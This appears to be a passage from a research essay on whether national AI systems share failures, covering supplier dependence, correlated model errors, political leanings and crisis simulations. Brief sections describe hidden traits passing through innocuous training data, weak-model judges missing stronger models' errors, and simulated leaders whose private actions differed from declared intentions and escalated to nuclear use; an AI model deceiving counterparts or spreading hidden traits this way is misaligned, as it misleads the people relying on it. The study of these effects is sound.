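Withdrawal, unlike error, is deliberate. To measure how exposed a group of states is, one can list for each state every supplier that could stop its system alone. A hitting set is a set of suppliers that includes at least one from every list. The size of the smallest hitting set is the fewest withdrawals that would disable every system. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a paper mainly about civilian control of computing infrastructure, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) use the same mathematics to find the fewest components whose removal would block every dangerous combination of AI agents. They connect this method to Raymond Reiter's 1987 work on diagnosing faults.

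The five states in this table are invented.

| State | Model | Where it runs | Suppliers that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rented from Lab P | Cloud X | Lab P, Cloud X |
| B | Adapted from Lab P's open weights | Cloud X | Cloud X |
| C | Rented from Lab Q | Cloud X | Lab Q, Cloud X |
| D | Trained from scratch | A local cloud brand that uses Cloud X's control software | Cloud X |
| E | Adapted from Lab P's open weights | A national data centre that Contractor Z operates | Contractor Z |

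If Cloud X withdraws, four of the five systems stop. If Contractor Z withdraws too, all five stop. No supplier appears in every row, so no single withdrawal could stop all five. State D can look independent because it trained its own model and uses a local brand. Sahoo and Shenk advise auditors to record who controls a service instead of whose name is on it, and to treat two brands with the same control system as a single point of failure. Similarly, if Cloud X and Contractor Z answer to the same government, a single order could stop all five systems.

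If State B also keeps a backup copy of its model on machines it runs itself, no combination of these suppliers can disable all five systems, at least until B's hardware wears out. The backup can be less capable than the main system and still be useful, as long as it can handle the most important tasks.

The table also shows that withdrawal and shared flaws can affect different states. Lab P can stop only State A's system, but a hidden flaw in the lab's base model could affect A, B and E. Replacing Cloud X would make four states harder to cut off, but it would not remove that flaw.

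### The case for sharing one algorithm

Raghavan has since become more sceptical of the concern he helped to establish. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than critics think, again focusing mainly on hiring.

If every firm uses the same hiring algorithm, a person it rejects may be rejected everywhere, but the total number of unemployed people stays the same because the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms. A firm that loses its first choice moves down the list and hires someone else. It is also unclear whether monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole social group, and a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

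The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose work Hedden and Raghavan discuss, is more concerned with which applicants a human considers at all. She argues that people whom a shared algorithm screens out everywhere could reasonably object if a cheap alternative, such as some randomness in each firm's screening, would reduce this exclusion rather than just shift it to other people. Cohen and colleagues write that someone who applies to many firms with similar models may in effect get only one try.

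The argument about jobs does not help much with national AI. A firm has to fill its vacancy, but nothing requires any state to catch a forgery that the others missed. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture could exclude more people where places are not limited. For example, every film award could go to the same actor. They also accept that if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, applicants would have better chances with several algorithms. Screening for threats is more like hiring with a fixed score, since a system raises an alarm whenever a score passes a threshold.

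Hedden and Raghavan's argument about information is harder to dismiss. Several independent algorithms hold more information than one equally good algorithm, but a single system could combine them all. They simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. A shared system that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best candidates. Firms using separate estimates came close behind, and firms sharing an ordinary algorithm were further behind. They add that separate decision-makers also make correlated errors in practice, so comparing monoculture with perfectly independent systems overstates its disadvantages.

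Hedden and Raghavan doubt that combining algorithms would always be practical, because somebody would have to reproduce the work behind each one. For states, a combined system would also carry the same risk of abuse as a single international AI project. Hedden and Raghavan assess the quality of decisions and do not consider that risk. States could get much of the benefit by running their own systems and sharing the results, but they would have to trust one another's reports.

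Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to monoculture concerns exploration. Suppose people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one that has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, a group that shares all its information may abandon it for good. Separate groups are less likely to make the same mistake, and Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period they are more likely to identify the better option. Real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately trying uncertain options, but the result is still a reason for countries to pursue different approaches to AI, even if some look less promising at first.

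### Strategy and motive

Most of these calculations treat failures as random. A hostile state would look for the forgery or cyberattack that defeats the most systems, and it could easily practise on a widely used base model with public weights. A flaw that causes one failure in 100 ordinary trials could then cause a failure every time the attacker uses it. Tests on ordinary cases may therefore make shared systems look safer against such an attacker than they are.

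Suppliers also make deliberate choices, and the hitting-set calculation shows which of them could disable the systems but not whether they would. A cloud company that cut off four countries would lose their business and frighten its other customers. But its government might get what it wanted just by threatening a cutoff, or might offer one of the four an exemption to break up their resistance. Sahoo and Shenk's agents cannot bargain like this because they follow fixed rules and do not learn or plan. The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model do act strategically, but they only choose between rankings, and neither firm wants to control the other.

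The survey *Jury theorems* explains that the jury theorem assumes one answer is objectively correct. This is reasonable when the question is whether a document is forged, but less so when it is whether a great power's conduct deserves sanctions. Kaniovski notes that much of the research also assumes sincere voting, meaning that jurors report what they believe. A government may have good reasons not to, and may stay silent about an ally's abuse or accuse a rival on weak evidence.

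Motives can have a common cause, just as errors can. Suppose five governments use the five independent systems from the earlier example to look for evidence that a great power is abusing its position. At least one system will detect an abuse 99.999% of the time. But if all five governments depend on that power for their defence, and this keeps them all silent in half the cases, abuses go unchallenged at least half the time, however different the AI systems are.

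## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

Only experiments can show how often separately built systems fail together. The classic experiment predates language models and tested N-version programming, a software method that dates from 1978. Separate teams each write their own version of the same program, all the versions run at once, and the majority result becomes the output. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently, and many engineers assumed they would.

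*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor in a simulated missile defence. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

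Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed on the same input. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened in about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two tests, eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a shared university did not explain the pattern.

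Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson later found that two programs could fail on the same inputs even when their faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. National AI systems could therefore fail together even if none had copied from another.

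Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests on average, and a majority vote of three failed about 40 times. The failure counts from 1986 imply that a vote of three independent programs would have failed about once. Separate development therefore reduced failures by a factor of roughly 17, rather than the several hundred expected from independence.

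Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, show a similar pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents, using five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs the agents wrote, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the agent product often made no difference. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs from different products whose failures could be compared, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

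A majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Voting corrects for a fault in one program, but not for a fault that two of the three share, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Agreement on wrong answers

AI models may share training data, designs and weights. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines what happens when many decision-makers rely on such shared components. Its component-sharing hypothesis is that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs.

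In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of hundreds of models from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the models chose the same wrong answer.

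| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Answers to choose from | Usually 10 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Rate if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |
| Effect of the same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
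| Effect if both models are well above average in accuracy | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. "Well above average" means one standard deviation above the average, a level that roughly a sixth of models exceed. Shared components increase agreement, as Bommasani and colleagues predicted, but most of the agreement remains when models come from different companies. On HELM, high accuracy has a far larger effect on agreement than a shared developer. Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models that look different may be converging in their outputs.

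The effect of shared architecture probably understates how much a derivative model inherits from its base, because the Hugging Face label describes a type of design, not whether a model started from someone else's weights. Falcon3, from a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, has the same label as Meta's Llama models, although its makers trained it themselves. Two Llama models on HELM, one of which adds vision to the other, an earlier text model, give a better indication. When both were wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. Retraining a model in a new language probably changes its answers more than adding vision does, so a national derivative may not stay that close to its base.

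Published information about models' origins can also be a poor guide to whether they make the same mistakes. An older Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models. A government that buys from two suppliers to avoid a common weakness could end up with two nearly identical models.

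Goel and colleagues used a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and reached a similar result, finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They compared how often two models give the same answer, right or wrong, with how often they would do so by chance given their accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent and chose wrong answers at random, they would agree on about 65% of questions, because both would be right on 64% and make the same mistake on just over 1%. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is about 0.42, because they have closed about 42% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

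Better models can share fewer mistakes in total even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, or 10% of all questions. Two stronger models might both be wrong on only 8% of questions and give the same wrong answer on three-quarters of those, or 6% of all questions. A state that switches to a better model may therefore be safer overall, even though a second model catches a smaller proportion of the remaining errors.

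Shared errors are a particular problem when one model checks another, for example if a state used its own AI to audit a foreign system. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong when they differed from its own. An auditor built on a weak national model would therefore miss some real errors in a stronger foreign system and report some errors that did not exist.

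Kim and colleagues also simulated employers that each interview the quarter of applicants their AI model ranks highest. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used a variety of real models, about 20% got none. Part of this gap may reflect applicants who were unsuitable for the job rather than model error. Employers that all used the same model excluded considerably more people, so using a variety of models helped somewhat.

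### Forecasting errors, and whether people copy them

Governments want AI to help them forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, and Spiro describes the three models as a single forecaster with noise.

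A correlation of 0.77 does not show that the models reasoned alike, because both models' errors are measured against the same outcomes. Two forecasters who knew nothing and chose their probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86 if half the events happened. Both would be too low whenever an event happened and too high whenever it didn't. Better evidence of similar reasoning is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

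If people adopt the models' errors, human judgement also becomes a weaker safeguard. Spiro looked for this in 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth as more information came out. Once Spiro allowed for that, the models' influence was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated, so it cannot rule one out. The crowd was also much more accurate than these models, so it had little reason to copy them. Officials with less forecasting experience might be more inclined to copy them.

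Spiro also compared the biases of people and models across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were closely correlated (0.87), and he infers that the models learned their biases from human writing. Five subject areas are too few to establish this. If he is right, training a model from scratch would not avoid these biases.

### Shared flaws or hard questions?

All of these results depend on a judgement about how much independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that a small change in that judgement can make most of the apparent problem disappear. Garg also co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues.

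Their main objection is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions are easy and two models always get them right, while each gets 60% of the hard ones right, so each is right 80% of the time overall. Even if they answer the hard questions independently, both are wrong on 8% of all questions. A calculation based only on their overall accuracy would predict 4%. The models seem to fail together twice as often as they should, although neither influences the other and they share no special flaw.

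Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and estimates its chance of a correct response to item i as

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here dᵢ sets how easy the item is, aᵢ sets how strongly success on it depends on ability, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues fitted this formula to the same two leaderboards and measured how much more the models agreed than it predicted. When they treated all items as equally difficult, the models looked strongly correlated. When they let difficulty vary, the excess agreement shrank substantially, and some pairs agreed slightly less than the formula predicted.

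This might mean that earlier studies mistook hard questions for monoculture. But the formula has to estimate which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If all the models in a test are alike, it can't distinguish a hard question from one that they all get wrong because of a shared flaw. In Jo and colleagues' second experiment, the correlations almost vanished when they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data. The similarity among those models became visible as they added models from other companies. Likewise, 40 simple models of one type that predicted people's incomes looked independent until other types were added to the comparison.

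The method can count a shared bias as difficulty, because it treats each possible answer as a separate item and a tempting wrong answer as one that is hard to reject. If every model tested gave 1 October as Taiwan's National Day, the method would count that date as hard to reject, when the cause might be text from China in the models' training data.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) faces a similar difficulty. Because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, it sets a baseline for each pair of models by estimating how often two wrong answers to a question match among the other models tested. This baseline is fairer than assuming random guesses, but it can hide a mistake that all the models share.

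Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible formula can explain any pattern of agreement between models, however strong, without any dependence between them. Statistics alone therefore cannot establish whether models are dependent, and researchers have to decide on other grounds how much agreement to treat as expected. Jo and colleagues recommend testing several reasonable baselines on a varied set of models and then investigating any differences.

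They did this for both leaderboards. On Hugging Face, a version of the formula with two kinds of ability divided the models into two groups. These groups matched the models' developers and families, not strengths in different subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that the Hugging Face models show some real monoculture. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or too similar for the test to work.

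When a state relies on other states to notice what it misses, a shared failure leaves it equally exposed whatever the cause. Knight and Leveson made the same point about software in operation, where it matters only whether programs fail on the same input. But the cause matters when a government decides how to respond. If the models fail together because they learned from the same text, a country can improve the group's protection by collecting different data. If the task is too hard for current AI, another model from a new developer will probably fail too, and the money would be better spent on research into better methods or on human experts.

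### Results from newer models

Most of the models in the leaderboard studies date from 2024 or earlier. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading American systems and Chinese ones from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. He measured how often every model failed on the same question, which cannot be determined from correlations between pairs. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. He had expected about 2% from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured rate, since every model with the correct answer would be marked wrong.

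The form of the question made a large difference. In a set of 130 multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science, no question was answered wrongly by every model. Chen then removed the answer options from 79 questions in the same collection, and all the models failed on 10 of them. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. Multiple-choice leaderboards may therefore make failure by every model look rarer than it would be in practice, where an intelligence analyst, for example, has no list of four possible answers to choose from. However, a panel of five AI models graded the open answers, and those models could have shared mistakes too.

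Chen also tested whether a mixture of models is better than one good model. Across 455 groups of three, a majority vote was on average less accurate than the group's best model, by 10 percentage points on a harder set of questions, because two weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. When he matched the models for quality, three different models beat three attempts by the best one by about 2.7 points on average. Diversity improved the result only among models of similar ability. However, these tests used voting, and a weak model can be more useful where an alarm from one model is enough.

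Choosing models from different families may give little protection against shared mistakes. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied how 15 open-weight models from five families judged true and false claims. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for models of different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for models of the same family. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher for models of different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

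A simplified calculation shows why this can happen. If two models each accept a proportion p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation r, both accept the same false claim with probability

p² + rp(1 − p).

If two models each have a 20% error rate and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of questions. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. A government that replaces a good model with a worse one from a different family could therefore end up with more shared errors, even if the correlation falls.

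*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that model family mattered even less when small models made rough estimates of quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, and the correlation was not measurably higher between models of the same family. At that level, estimates from 30 models contain less information than two independent estimates. Removing questions whose official answers looked doubtful changed the models' shared errors by only about 5%.

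In these experiments, models tend to make similar mistakes even when they come from different families and companies. Sharing a family or company adds fairly little by comparison. Training text is an obvious possible cause of the overall similarity, but none of the experiments separates its effect from those of the models' similar designs and the hard questions they all face.

### What the tests can say about national systems

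These researchers mostly chose models because they were on a leaderboard, popular or easy to obtain, and did not set out to compare countries. Kim and colleagues' Hugging Face sample is mostly company models and adaptations of them by others, although it includes a few models with national backing, such as Falcon3. How far the results apply to national systems therefore depends mainly on how states obtain their models.

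Two governments that rent the same model have the same errors, apart from differences caused by their instructions, data and settings. Adapting open weights should produce some variety in errors, but it can be very little, as with the two Llama models that agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. None of the experiments measured how much of a base model's error pattern survives the kind of retraining that Taiwan or Singapore carried out.

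Training from scratch removes the inherited weights, but the agreement between different companies' models suggests that it would not remove most of the similarity. National models also tend to be weaker than the leading models. Based on Kim and colleagues' findings, this should make their errors less like the leaders' errors, though partly because they would get many more questions wrong.

Chen's sample is more informative about the two producer states. Every Chinese and American model in it failed the 17 mathematics problems. If the same held for forged evidence or hostile software, both countries' systems would miss some cases, and a third state that rented from both would still miss them. But the 5.2% rate does not carry over to those tasks, because mathematics problems are not designed to deceive.

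National systems are most likely to differ from other models where they have information that the others lack. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four language models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the features of 300 of the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the questions. A country with its own archives, or with experts on a script that is rare online, could train a model to correct such errors. But knowing a local script better would not necessarily help the model recognise a cyberattack, and whether models have similar political leanings would need to be tested separately.

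To test whether national models make the same mistakes as other models, researchers could give them, their base models and a broad range of others the same questions, including some that draw on local knowledge and some without answer options. Comparing each national model with its base would show how many errors it had inherited, and including the broad range would help researchers distinguish shared flaws from hard questions. This need not be expensive, since Chen's reported experiments, including those on all 67 models, cost about $270.

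## Experiments on political values, strategy and inherited traits

AI systems that make the same factual mistakes can still give opposing political judgments. A Chinese and an American model might both fail to detect a forged document, yet give different answers about whether the Chinese or American government is abusing its power. That difference could help restrain both governments, if it exists and persists when other states adapt the models. Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires and simulations, which test the models' answers and don't measure how governments that use them behave.

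### Do models favour their makers' politics?

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They used this indirect method because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers when it is asked for its opinions directly.

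The largest differences between Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English followed familiar political lines. The American models described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Two governments with such systems could scrutinise each other even if neither system was reliable about its own side.

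Some of this gap comes from language. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, with answers in Russian, for example, more critical of the West. Buyl and colleagues also found differences between models from different regions when they averaged each model's answers over its languages. But the Arab models answered only in Arabic and English, and several Chinese ones only in Chinese and English, so the averages do not fully separate the effect of the maker from the effect of the language. China's legal requirement that chatbots adhere to "core socialist" values is a plausible cause of the Chinese results, but the study did not try to identify causes.

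Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with equality and the environment, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Baidu's model leaned more towards central planning than Alibaba's. A government that wants a politically different second opinion may therefore be able to get one from another domestic model.

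*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) seems to contradict these results. It found that Chinese-made models matched American culture better than American-made models did, whether asked in English or Chinese, and concluded that users need not worry about Chinese models imposing misaligned values. But a model that matches American culture, for example in its attitudes to family or religion, could still give Beijing's account of political events such as the Hong Kong protests.

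### Do national models reflect national opinion?

Models from the leading companies poorly reflect the views of people in most countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models' answers with the World Values Survey, which asks people around the world about their beliefs, and found a good match for only a few countries. Governments often hope that a model of their own will reflect their people's views better.

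Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested that hope in India. They compared six models built for Indian users with six global ones, including several that the Indian developers had used as bases. One test used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion differ. For each question, the researchers measured the similarity S between two sets of answers, from 0 to 1, and calculated the model's tilt as

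(S(model, India) − S(model, US)) / (1 − S(India, US)).

A tilt of 1 means the model fully matches Indian opinion, −1 means it fully matches American opinion, and 0 means it is equally close to both. Suppose a model's similarity is 0.5 to Indian opinion and 0.6 to American opinion, and the similarity between the two countries' opinions is 0.5. The model's tilt is −0.2, a fifth of the way from neutral to fully American.

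No model showed a statistically significant tilt towards India. Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, had a tilt of about −0.22. Asking questions in Hindi moved the models towards Indian opinion by only 0.06 on average. In a separate test of ten questions about values, using the models' default instructions, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indian model was.

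The tilt extends to foreign policy. In the survey, 51% of Americans but only 13% of Indians called Iran's government a great danger to the Middle East and world peace. Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 48%. An Indian official who asked the model for a second opinion on Iran might get a view close to that of the American public.

A check on power should not always match public opinion, though. In the survey, 53% of Indians called military rule a somewhat or very good way to govern, compared with 17% of Americans. Sarvam-M assigned a 98% probability to the answer "very bad". On this question, a model whose answers differed from the public's might protect citizens better than one whose answers matched.

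Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of training text that reflects Indian life, especially for the first and largest stage of training. The Indian models in their study were fairly small, and several were adapted from foreign ones, so a large model trained from scratch on better local data might still succeed. In the study by Buyl and colleagues, the German model Teuken, whose developers set out to reflect European values, differed clearly from the other models in French and Spanish. This suggests that a developer can give a model a distinct political character, but it does not show that Teuken matches what Europeans think.

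Political variety may also shrink as models improve. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested whether models' choices between possible outcomes fit a utility function, a consistent ranking of how desirable each outcome is. It found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and that different models' values became more alike as the models grew. If that continues, national models could lose some of their political independence as they catch up with the leading ones. The differences that Buyl and colleagues found between large commercial models suggest that developers' choices can still counteract this.

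### What a derivative inherits

A state that adapts a foreign base model needs to know which of that model's leanings will survive further training. Comparing an adapted model with its base helps to answer this. Sarvam-M, an adaptation of a model by the French company Mistral, surprisingly tilted further towards American opinion than its base did. Inheritance cannot explain the increase, so something in the further training must have caused it.

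Retraining did not reliably improve knowledge of Indian customs either. On questions about them, Sarvam-M scored 79%, compared with 81% for its base model. Gajendra, a derivative of Llama 2, scored 45%, compared with 57% for Llama 2 itself. Aryabhatta scored 53%, slightly above the 50% for Google's Gemma, on which it is based, but it did worse than Gemma on American customs.

Text used for retraining can pass on a trait that nobody can see in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this. They instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes began to prefer cats too. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and another team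 found it in a small Gemma model.

The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they had different ones. Some states lack enough text in their own language and use AI to generate more. If several governments adapt the same base model and exchange such text, one model's leaning could spread to the others, and searching the text for political content would not reveal it. But a liking for cats is far simpler than a view on Taiwan's status, and the experiment does not show that political views would pass on as easily.

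The cause is also in dispute. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of further training that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a government could reduce the risk by retraining all the weights, but that would take more computing power.

A derivative might also inherit its base model's refusals. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes complaints that DeepSeek's model does not answer questions about the events in Tiananmen Square or relations between China and Taiwan. It warns that such biases will matter more as other institutions build on open models. A state could look for them by asking the Chinese base model and its own derivative the same sensitive questions in several languages. It would also have to check the content of the answers, because a model trained to respond may still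 give a slanted account, which is harder to notice than a refusal.

### Advice in a crisis

A model's political leanings matter most if they change what a government does. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 foreign-policy scenarios written by experts. They assigned different countries to the roles in these scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each question offered two or three courses of action.

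The models differed significantly only on escalation. In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time when given two options, while the smallest Llama 3.1 model did so about 45% of the time. Alibaba's Qwen2 was also among the most escalatory. A later version of the study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added DeepSeek V3 to that group.

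The results in *Hawkish AI?* do not show that a model's nationality causes escalation, although the paper describes escalation as a tendency of Chinese models. Google's Gemini and the small Llama model behaved much like the Chinese ones. A larger Llama model from the same company and generation chose force far less often than the small one (26 percentage points less when three options were available). A government would learn more from testing a model than from knowing its country of origin.

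All the models, including DeepSeek's, also gave more hawkish advice to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia and China, a bias that did not follow their makers' interests. If both sides in a crisis relied on these models, the Western governments would tend to receive the more aggressive recommendations, whichever of these models they used.

The alliance scenarios asked whether a state should balance against a threatening power or do something else, such as join it or leave resistance to others. All seven models usually recommended balancing, and at similar rates. If governments followed this advice, AI could make them slightly more willing to resist a dominant power. But Jensen and colleagues point out that the models chose balancing so often partly because it was an option in every alliance question, while each alternative appeared in only some. They also tested the models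 only in English, and mostly on scenarios about rich and powerful states. Given how much language affected the political assessments, a foreign ministry working in Hindi or Arabic might get different advice.

### Copies on opposite sides

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, responding to each other over many turns. On each turn, both models declared an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the declared intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

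The models had distinct styles, which changed with the circumstances. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. Without a deadline it played cautiously, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate against it even though it held more nuclear power. With a deadline it struck suddenly. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the story.

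GPT-5.2's losses illustrate that an equally capable system does little to restrain a rival that expects it never to act. They also show that a model can look safe in one test and dangerous in another. A government that had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged GPT-5.2.

Despite their different styles, none of the models ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. Of 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up, only a quarter led the opponent to de-escalate. Two governments could use models from rival companies and still find that neither recommended backing down.

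Payne also had each model play one game against a copy of itself, and all three games reached nuclear use within six turns. The two copies of Claude finished their game in seven turns. Sharing a model therefore did not make the two sides friendly, because each copy pursued the aims of the country it represented. This is evidence that AI systems that different states build on the same base model can still resist one another. But when both sides reason in the same way, they may also make the same strategic mistake.

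All three models were American, so the games provide no evidence about Chinese or national systems. The models also played leaders with full authority, and no human could overrule them. In known uses, AI has a more limited role. Jensen and colleagues describe an American Air Force platform that lets service members experiment with generative AI, and Payne writes that defence ministries are exploring AI for intelligence analysis and planning. Officials in those settings can reject a model's advice, but the games do not show how often a tired official with little time would do so.

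### Agreement without communication

A group of states is better protected if its systems do not all search in the same places. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested whether models can deliberately choose differently from one another. They gave 16 models and 301 people 12 simple tasks, such as naming any city in the world. Some participants only had to give a valid answer. Others earned a reward if they matched a partner they could not see or communicate with, or if they differed from one.

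The table shows how often two partners gave the same answer.

| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, averaged over all pairs | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models responded to the reward for differing, but copies still gave the same answer more than a quarter of the time. Two partners picking at random from 100 cities would match only 1% of the time. In their written reasoning, the models often made a sensible plan to choose something obscure, but two copies with the same plan tend to choose the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy reduced agreement by only two percentage points.

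Gemma 3 did much worse than the other models, with two copies agreeing 93% of the time even when they were rewarded for differing. Singapore and Ukraine have built national models on the Gemma family, although retraining may have made those models less predictable.

The problem has simple remedies. When Ballestero and colleagues asked each model to list 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement fell to 12% between copies and 3% between different models. Allied intelligence agencies that divide up suspicious cases could also talk to each other, which the experiment did not allow.

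Using several suppliers may not be enough if their models share preferences. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier, which attracted up to 76% of requests. Some of this agreement may have been sensible, if that carrier offered a good price and record. Dividing the agents among the three companies' models had no clearly detectable effect on market concentration, but showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced it by a third. By analogy, states might gain more from telling one another which threats they are already investigating than from buying from different AI companies.

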